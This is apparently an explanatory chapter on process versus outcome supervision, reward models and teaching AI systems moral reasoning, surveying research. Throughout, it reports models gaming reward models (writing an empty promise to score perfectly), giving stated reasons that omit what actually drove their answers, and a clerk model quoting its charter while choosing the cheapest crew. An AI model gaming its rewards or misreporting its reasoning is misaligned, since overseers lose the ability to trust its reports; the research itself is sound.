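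Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cheese preferences had the same problem because every value under consideration supported a preference for cream cheese. To teach a model which principle should take priority, developers also need examples in which the principles conflict. They may not need many, given how much the clerk's behaviour changed after 164 examples.

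## Supervising reasons as well as answers

Besides giving a model explanations to read, developers can have it write out its own reasoning and then mark it. Suppose a model argues as follows about the manager's nephew:

1. He saw the shift list the night before anyone else.
2. It is always unfair to benefit from an advantage that others can't have.
3. So it was unfair of him to use what he saw.

The conclusion is right, but step 2 is the principle Kim gave up when she considered the colleague who gets the emergency shifts because he lives next door. *Outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer, so this argument earns full marks and the model becomes more likely to use step 2 again. *Process supervision* grades the steps, so the model loses marks for step 2.

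| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. He saw the list early | no mark | right |
| 2. Exclusive advantages are always unfair | no mark | wrong |
| 3. So it was unfair | right | unclear |

Step 3 is awkward to mark because it is true but depends on an earlier mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids the problem by recording only the position of the first wrong step. The recorded position is 2 here, and it would be 4 if all three steps were right.

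Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two kinds of supervision by the data they provide. Let $s_h$ be the argument so far, $a_h$ the step the model adds to it, and $r_h$ the score for that step. For an argument with $H$ steps, the learner sees

$$\text{process: } (s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H), \qquad \text{outcome: } (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R), \quad R = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h.$$

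Under this definition, a learner can often work out the step scores from the totals. Suppose each step scores 0 or 1 and the three-step argument about the nephew scores 2. Replacing step 2 with Kim's revised principle, which allows advantages that relate to doing the job well, raises the total to 3. Every step in the new argument must then score 1, so the old step 2 scored 0. Jia and colleagues prove that the extra data needed to learn from totals instead of step scores grows only as a power of the number of steps, if the examples cover the steps the learner will have to judge.

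However, "unfair" is the right verdict on the nephew with either version of step 2, so collecting more verdicts on his case would not expose the mistake, but a verdict on the colleague who lives next door would.

### Origins in mathematics

Researchers first compared the two kinds of supervision on mathematics problems. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) trained a DeepMind language model on word problems for schoolchildren. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step, which they called *trace error*. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. The model correctly multiplied six by two, but its stated reason was that "there are 2 days in a day".

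A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people's worked solutions. But the answer-trained model had a much higher trace error, at 19.8% against 11.4%.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. To their surprise, its predictions agreed with people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than computing the answer. But they warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the outcome, for example when a system manipulates its users into saying they are satisfied.

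*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback. Annotators working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a *process reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gave the three steps about the nephew 0.98, 0.1 and 0.9, the argument would score about 0.09, despite its conclusion.

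When this model chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2% of the time. On new science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, and process supervision again did better. The scores are now only of historical interest, but process reward models have spread to many other tasks.

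### Why a moral step has no answer key

Human labeling is expensive, so developers have found other ways to label steps. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the usual sources of labels are now human annotators, automated judges and *rollouts*. With rollouts, a model completes the solution many times from a given step. The step's score is the fraction of these attempts that reach the known answer, so a step scores 0.75 if six of eight attempts do. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes methods that derive step rewards from outcome labels alone.

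A rollout measures whether a step leads to the right answer, which in mathematics is a good sign that the step is correct. This measure would fail badly on the argument about the nephew. Nearly every continuation from step 2 would reach the right verdict, that he acted unfairly, so the bad principle would score close to 1.

A developer also can't look up whether a moral step is correct, because no calculation can settle whether Owen is right to accept "She killed him, so it was wrong" or Marta is right to reject it. Even people who agree may mark the same step differently if one has a defeater in mind. Other fields have a milder version of this problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model acts as an agent, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate its correctness from the outcome.

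People who mark steps in moral reasoning are therefore giving opinions, and a process reward model trained on their marks learns to predict such opinions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such a model can also reward steps that only look plausible.

### Learning when no feedback is perfect

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a research agenda for learners that can't fully trust any of their feedback. He called it *learning normativity*, where normativity is roughly what people express with the word "should". In his main example, children learn to tell correct English from mistakes, even though the adults they learn from make mistakes and can't state most of the rules. A system that only imitated the adults would copy their mistakes.

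Demski wants a learner to be able to conclude that a whole type of feedback is unreliable, and to reinterpret feedback it has already received. The system that sorts complaints about shifts might discover that people call a rota unfair much more readily on the day they lose a shift. It should then give less weight to every label collected on such a day, including the old ones.

He also wants people to be able to correct the system at every level. They might tell it that a particular rota was fair, or that it should discount complaints made in anger. They might also object to how it decides which complaints were made in anger. The levels have no natural end, and nobody can give feedback on infinitely many of them, so what the system learns at one level has to carry over to the others.

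Demski's *process-level feedback*, the part closest to process supervision, lets people object to how a system reached an answer even when they have no complaint about the answer. For example, a system might take "what people value" to mean "whatever they will press the approval button for". This theory would predict their approval perfectly, so their verdicts on answers would never count against it. But it would imply that manipulating people into pressing the button gives them what they value. People could reject the theory only by giving feedback on the reasoning.

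Such feedback is hard to fit into ordinary Bayesian learning. Suppose a learner gives each of five hypotheses about unfairness a probability of 0.2. Three of them are versions of the idea that unfairness is whatever makes people complain. People reject one of the three, so the learner deletes it and rescales the rest to add up to 1. This raises the probability of each of the other two versions from 0.2 to 0.25, although they have the same fault. To lower their probabilities instead, the learner would need beliefs about what makes a hypothesis bad. If a separate supervising part of the system holds those beliefs, people also need a way to correct that part.

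Demski tried to build a learner that meets these demands out of *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the better options in a fairly safe set instead of always taking the best one. In his design, quantilizers also choose the values and safe sets that other quantilizers use. He concluded that the design couldn't properly reinterpret old feedback, and that people might be unable to correct harmful reasoning at the very start of the process.

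Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman raise the main objections in their review. They doubt that language has one standard of correctness to learn, because journalists and novelists follow different norms. They also argue that learning to translate what people say into what they mean only restates the problem, since the system would have to learn the translation from more feedback it can't trust. A system that judges its own way of learning avoids needing an endless series of supervisors, but what it finally learns depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such systems might never agree. People may also be poor judges of very abstract questions about learning. Most can say whether a rota is fair, but few have useful opinions about how to revise a method for weighing complaints.

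These objections count against the agenda as a plan for building something, but it doesn't yet claim to be one. It is more useful as a list of requirements, and ordinary process supervision meets few of them. Training a process reward model treats people's ratings of the steps as correct, just as training an outcome reward model treats their ratings of the final answers as correct.

### Right choices with bad reasons

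Many developers now use *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. These models are usually rewarded for choosing the answer that people preferred, so they get only outcome supervision themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) measured how often a right choice came with a flawed critique. A critique counted as flawed if it had too little in common with what a human annotator had written about the same two answers. By this measure, critiques were flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those made by a small model built for the task.

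In one example, a model correctly preferred one of two accounts of the French Revolution. It cited the account's better structure and said that both were factually correct, but the human annotator had preferred that account because the other contained historical errors.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge having only two options. A judge that understands half of the comparisons and guesses the rest will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right choices will be guesses. If it had to name a number between 1 and 1,000 instead, only about one right answer in a thousand would be a guess. When the researchers checked solutions to mathematics problems, they very rarely found a right answer with invalid reasoning. Labels like "fair" and "unfair" have the same weakness because they also offer only two options.

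Their remedy is to add a bonus for agreeing with the human critique. A model extracts the main points from the human critique $h$ and from the reward model's critique $\hat c$, then calculates their similarity $S(h, \hat c)$. This is high only if the reward model found most of the human's points and added few others. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format,}\\ 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong,}\\ 1 + \lambda\, R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the choice is right,}\end{cases}$$

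where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the similarity is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bonus. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a right choice earns 1.5 with a good critique and 1 with a bad one, so a lucky guess still earns most of the reward.

The human critiques seem essential. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or not. Assessments by the model GPT-5 mini matched these labels only 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, but 86% of the time when it compared them with human ones. Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus where there were none.

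With the bonus, a small reward model's average accuracy on seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports a rise to 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The effect on a chatbot trained with the reward model was larger. On average, four AI judges preferred its answers 52% of the time and those of a chatbot trained without the bonus 39% of the time.

### Rationale consistency

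Another team at Alibaba, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the same problem more finely. They used GPT-5 to break annotators' explanations into separate reasons, then had each model list its own reasons and choose an answer. Another model matched the two lists. Each of the model's reasons could match only one human reason, so a single vague remark couldn't earn credit for several. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human reasons that the model found:

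$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{|H_k|},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $H_k$ is the set of human reasons for comparison $k$, and $S_k$ is the number of them that the model matched, counting partial matches as fractions.

In one comparison, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips, with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress. A human expert preferred answer B for the reasons below. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini also chose B.

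| The expert's reasons | o3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| A never mentions the name "Tips" | found | missed |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | found | missed |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | found | missed |
| **Rationale consistency** | **3/4 = 75%** | **0/4 = 0%** |

o3-mini praised B's emoji and clear labels. It also gave B credit for the heading "Under 100 Characters", apparently without checking the length of either answer. The expert's last reason counts *against* the better answer, so it is the sort of outweighed consideration that a label can't record.

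Across 19 models, the best found only about 40% of the human reasons. Binghai Wang and colleagues call making the right choice for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. These results give no evidence of pretence, and o3-mini may just have been careless.

To train better judges, they multiply a reward for the reasons by a reward for the choice:

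$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the model lists more of the human reasons and ranks them nearer the top. If o3's three matching reasons came first, its rationale score would be $(1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75$. If an irrelevant reason came before them, the score would be $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac23 + \tfrac34)/4 \approx 0.48$. o3-mini's rationale score would be 0, although it chose correctly. The researchers also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model began to make choices that contradicted its own reasons.

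Rewarding only the choice made the models' reasons worse than they had been before training:

| Rationale consistency | Before training | Rewarding the choice only | Rewarding choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |

After training on choices alone, 62% of the model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. With the combined reward, this almost never happened. The larger of two models also improved its accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, two standard tests of reward models. But its agreement with people's reasons barely improved on creative writing, where different annotators had written the explanations, so much of what it learned may have been specific to one set of data.

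Both teams at Alibaba give no credit for reasons that lead to the wrong choice. This worked well in their experiments, where a wrong choice nearly always came with a poor critique. It would work less well for moral questions on which people disagree. If the label for the doctor's lethal injection were "wrong", Marta would get no credit for pointing out that the man was in pain and had asked to die, although Owen might agree that both facts matter. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly criticises methods that give a whole answer one score, because they penalise the correct steps in failed answers and reinforce the mistakes in successful ones.

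The human critiques are also mostly about the quality of chatbots' answers. The annotators compared replies to general, scientific, programming and multilingual requests, so even matching their reasons perfectly would teach a model why people dislike hashtags in advertisements, but not what they mean by "unfair". The reasons they wrote down may also not be the ones behind their preferences. And a model that identified a real flaw nobody had mentioned would get no credit for it.

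### Marking moral reasoning

For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts with a background in moral philosophy to write criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Each of the 23,018 criteria describes one thing that good reasoning should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A model gets the top score if its reasoning meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

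The criteria are meant to reward good reasoning whatever it concludes. To test this, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions about 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant. So it seems possible to grade moral reasoning without first agreeing on a verdict, which the Alibaba teams' rewards can't do.

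Chiu and colleagues then used an AI judge to mark the reasoning traces of 14 models from 2025. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against one another. A model's performance in mathematics or programming didn't predict its score.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these results make models look worse than they are. An answer to someone with a dilemma needn't mention every relevant consideration, so the researchers asked models to write criteria, as the experts had. The lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included, while the same models' ordinary answers covered 68% to 72%. The models also raised many points the experts had left out.

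Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke MoReBench's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. When they had models rewrite these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The study makes a good case that the original criteria were too demanding, and the experts' own scores of about 0.5 support this. Its evidence that models reason well is weaker. A tiny model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the experts' points when it wrote a list, so covering them may not take much understanding. Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to Claude Opus 4.6 at 90.2 and above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as the leading ones, or the new criteria are too lenient to tell them apart. GPT-5.4, which proposed the rewrites, was also one of the models tested. Zhu and Lazar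 acknowledge that listing considerations is different from organising them into a sound argument, and that criteria of this kind can't establish whether an argument is logically valid.

Even good criteria of this sort leave out much of what a value learner needs. A criterion that the reasoning should mention the friend's feelings shows that an expert thinks they are relevant, but not whether the expert accepts "It would hurt her, so it would be wrong", or would take that back on learning that the friend had asked for an honest opinion. Chiu and colleagues also had experts write criteria for reasoning within five particular moral theories, including Kant's and utilitarianism. A model could get full marks on all five sets without having learned which theory, if any, is right about what "wrong" refers to.

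## When stated reasoning earns the reward

Suppose a company rewards its complaints model for explanations that staff accept, and staff tend to accept explanations that point to an advantage others couldn't have had. The model can earn their approval by looking for such an advantage before it decides, or by deciding in some other way and mentioning one afterwards. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure.

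The worry about rewarding reasons can be set out as an argument:

1. Training rewards a model for the reasons it writes.
2. The scorer sees only the text of those reasons.
3. A model can write text that resembles good reasoning without reasoning well.
4. So training may favour the resemblance over the reasoning.

Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding only answers (outcome supervision), but *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that this encourages models to guess answers and check them instead of deriving them.

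The scorer, whether a person or a reward model, usually has only text to judge from. But developers can give it more information, such as the right verdict, a reference solution, or the model's answers to related questions.

The argument covers two failures. A reward model may give high marks to a bad argument because it is fluent, as when "It is always unfair to benefit from an advantage that others can't have" scores well for sounding principled. Or the trained model may write a good argument that played no part in producing its answer. A perfect judge of arguments would prevent the first failure but not the second, because in the second case the argument is good.

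### Scorers that reward fluency

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) looked for the first failure in process reward models for mathematics. They changed worked solutions and compared the scores, which run from 0 to 1. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, lowered the average score by at most 0.04. This is encouraging because the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that process reward models have tended to prefer longer steps even when the logic is the same.

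The reward models detected real errors much less consistently. When the researchers changed the numbers in a question so that the solution no longer fitted it, one model's average score fell by 0.85 and the other's by 0.45. Adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the scores by 0.78 and 0.15. For solutions paired with the wrong question, the paper's text and table conflict on which model did better. Deliberate attacks greatly raised the smallest reward model's scores for flawed solutions but had little or no effect on the larger models' scores.

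Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, using a process reward model's scores as the only reward. Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The two reward models they used failed in different ways.

One of them looks for mistakes and scores a solution by its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contained no mathematical claims, so there were no mistakes to penalize. A model that answered every complaint about shifts with "We need to consider everyone's interests" might score well for the same reason.

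With the other reward model, the language model wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its higher score came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Accuracy barely moved, so the other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. Surprisingly, rewording had made almost no difference to ordinary solutions in an earlier test. That test used a larger version of this reward model, which may explain part of the contrast. But a reward model could also ignore style in ordinary text and still reward the unusual style that a language model develops in training. If so, testing a scorer on ordinary explanations of what is unfair would show little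 about how well it would work as a training signal.

The reward models had only 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and the language model only 1.5 billion. A language model that small probably couldn't have solved many AIME problems however it was trained, so writing more impressive text may have been the only way it could raise its score. Developers would also normally check the answers to mathematics problems, which is how Tiwari and colleagues knew that the rewards were misleading. If a reward model for moral reasoning had the same fault, developers couldn't detect it by measuring accuracy.

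### Reasons that did not produce the answer

The second failure is a lack of *faithfulness*, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gives a standard formal version for AI judges that rank texts. Let $r$ be the ranking, $e$ the judge's explanation, and $X$ the features of the texts that determined the ranking. A faithful explanation should satisfy

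$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

which means that someone who already knew those features would learn nothing more about the ranking from the explanation. This condition is too weak by itself, because a judge that always wrote "I read both texts carefully" would satisfy it. In practice, the paper checks whether changing something irrelevant affects the ranking or the explanation. A judge could pass this test too and still give reasons that it hadn't used.

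Other researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint toward one option. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful reasoning trace (the steps a model writes before its answer) should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. When the hint changed the answer, the models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The average was 53.9% when the hint was somebody's opinion. Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

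Small differences between such figures mean little. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

It also matters which text one reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where it had changed the answer, both in the trace and in the answer that a user would see:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
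|---|---|---|
| **Trace mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace omits it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The visible answers omitted the hint about two thirds of the time, while the traces omitted it only about one time in eight, though mentioning the hint doesn't necessarily mean admitting its influence. Reading the trace is a little like overhearing Kim's thoughts about the shifts instead of asking her to justify her complaint. Because the traces are more informative than the answers, a developer who rewards traces for looking good risks spoiling the better source of evidence.

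The questions in these experiments had right answers. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (*The Judge Who Never Admits*, 2026) had six older models compare pairs of texts that carried irrelevant labels. The labels often changed the models' verdicts, but their written reasons rarely mentioned the labels. Two models mentioned one kind of label about half the time when comparing factual explanations (46% and 57%), but hardly ever when comparing creative writing (0% and 5%). Judgments of fairness may be more like comparing creative writing, because there are fewer facts to check them against.

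### Does the model need its trace?

A trace might fail to reflect the cause of an answer simply because the model had already settled on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting traces short and making the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives to its final answer after the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens. They define the causal importance of the reasoning as

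$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If CIR is near zero, the model would have given the same answer without the trace.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On 17, it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the trace alone. Where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well, so traces can stop contributing much to the answers even when training doesn't reward the traces themselves.

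A trace can still be accurate when the model didn't need it to reach its answer. Someone who sees at a glance that a proof works can still write down accurately why it does. A model can also write a good trace and then give an answer that doesn't follow from it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model whose reward depended on giving the same answer in most of its attempts. It learned to answer 0 to unrelated science questions, including one where it had correctly worked out in its trace that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar.

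Traces seem to be more informative when a model needs them to do the task. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit simple loopholes did not consistently say so in their traces. This is probably because they could exploit the loopholes without written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading traces can still be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a trace.) In other work, OpenAI found that models have surprisingly little control over what their traces contain.

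This is less reassuring for moral judgments. Owen can conclude that the doctor's injection was wrong without writing out his reasoning at length, and a language model probably can too. So its traces about such cases may be no more reliable than its traces about simple loopholes.

### When resemblance pays

Even if a model can write reasons it doesn't use, training won't necessarily encourage it to. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* divides the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text of the trace. Training is more likely to break the chain of thought when the two conflict, so that the model needs to write something to get the output right but is penalized for writing it. In one experiment, a model had to track coin flips and was penalized for long traces. It began to use abbreviations that made it unclear what it was reasoning about.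 The risk is lower when the trace reward fits what the task requires or has no bearing on it.

A value learner could easily face a conflict between predicting people's verdicts and giving reasons they endorse. Cushman and colleagues found that people judged harm to be worse when someone caused it by physical contact, but many then rejected that principle. Suppose developers reward a model for both accurate predictions and endorsed reasons. Its predictions will be best if it takes contact into account, but its reasons will score best if they never mention contact, so it can get both rewards by using one principle and stating another. To avoid this, developers would have to collect verdicts that people still hold after reflection, or allow the model to say that a verdict depends on something people wouldn't defend.

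Some evidence suggests that a little exposure does no obvious damage. OpenAI discovered that AI graders in some of its reinforcement learning had accidentally been able to see the reasoning traces of the models they were grading. Its analysis found no clear harm to how well people can monitor the models, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The review adds that Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. But accidental access puts much less pressure on stated reasoning than a reward for writing reasons that people like.

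### Counting human reasons

The two teams at Alibaba had their scorers compare a model's reasons with reasons that people had written, rather than judge the model's text alone. Training then pushes the model to do well on that comparison.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues began by rewarding *recall*, the share of the human reasons that the model found. Recall doesn't depend on how many other reasons the model gives. If an expert gave four reasons, a model that lists four and matches three has a recall of 75%, while one that lists forty and matches all four has a recall of 100%. With this reward, the team's model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its results on other tests got worse.

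They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's own reasons that match:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The short list now scores 0.75 and the long one about 0.18. But in longer training runs, the model began repeating the same criticism. Its score for reasons rose while its choices got worse, so the team told the matching model to check for repetition.

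Rationale consistency, the measure used by Binghai Wang and colleagues, is also a form of recall, so a model can raise its score by listing more reasons. They therefore made every model list the same number of reasons, such as five, during testing. One-to-one matching stops one vague remark from counting several times, but it doesn't discourage long lists. They dropped the length limit during training. The training reward was higher when the matching reasons came first, but any number of irrelevant reasons at the end didn't lower it.

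The first team could recognise the problem because the lists were absurdly long or repetitive. A model would be much harder to catch if it had learned which considerations people usually raise about fairness and listed a sensible number of them regardless of the case.

### Defences

One defence is the Alibaba teams' rule that a wrong verdict earns no reward, whatever the reasons given. Under this rule, the model that promised to solve the problem and then stopped would have earned nothing. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining process supervision with checks on the outcome. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues removed the rule, their reward model's average accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 62.8%, but its agreement with human reasons stalled or declined late in training. A check on the verdict also can't detect an invented explanation when the verdict is correct.

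Another defence is to keep retraining the scorer. When the same team left the second model, which stands in for missing human critiques, unchanged, it became less accurate during training because the critiques it had to judge no longer resembled those it had learned from. Updating it throughout training kept it accurate. This required no new human critiques, since the team could compare the latest model critiques with the old human ones. But updating can't correct a fault in the human critiques or in how model critiques are matched to them, and it didn't prevent the repetition problem.

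Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train the reward model in advance against an opponent that tries to turn correct steps in mathematical solutions into mistakes the reward model will accept. The opponent earns 1 point if it succeeds, 0 if the reward model catches the mistake, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gains a point for each step it classifies correctly and loses one for each error. As the opponent improves, the reward model trains on subtler mistakes. Models guided by this reward model scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the best rival reward model.

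Juneja and colleagues didn't train a language model to maximise the new scores, so their results don't show that their reward model would have passed the test that the ones in Tiwari's study failed. Their method also needs a program that compares each altered step with a reference solution to decide whether the step is wrong. For moral arguments, nobody has reference solutions that both Marta and Owen would accept. Using Marta's arguments as the reference would train the reward model to treat Owen's as mistakes.

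Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, check a model's reasoning trace against its behaviour. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's opinion. A second model reads the trace and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. The trace earns a reward if the prediction is correct, so the model is likely to lose the reward if its trace leaves out a cue that changed the answer or attributes the answer to a cue that didn't change it. Hase and Potts penalise the model for a trace that misleads the reader about the cue, not for relying on the cue.

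This is close to testing for defeaters. If a model says that the nephew acted unfairly because he had a head start, a reader should be able to predict that it would change its verdict if everyone had seen the list the night before. Hase and Potts tried the method on several kinds of question, including moral ones from the ETHICS dataset. It improved cue detection by about 35 points on a measure that counts both missed cues and false alarms. Predictions improved by only about 2 points when the questions were changed in more varied ways. The training also failed to carry over from cues that favour an answer to cues that count against one. So the method works best when researchers already know which influence to look for, and a value learner often won't know that.

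Finally, developers can teach a model reasons without scoring the traces it writes, as model spec midtraining does with documents. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes an earlier method that trains a model on examples of reasoning about a written safety specification, not only on the labels the specification would support. Yu and colleagues found that using a few good traces as examples before reinforcement learning made a model's later traces more important to its answers and easier to check. They got similar improvements without examples, and with no loss of accuracy, by adding their two measures to the reward, though this again rewards properties of the trace.

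A model trained on examples has no score to exploit, but it can still learn to imitate the wording of good reasons without using them. For example, the clerk model that Baines and colleagues trained quoted its charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew.
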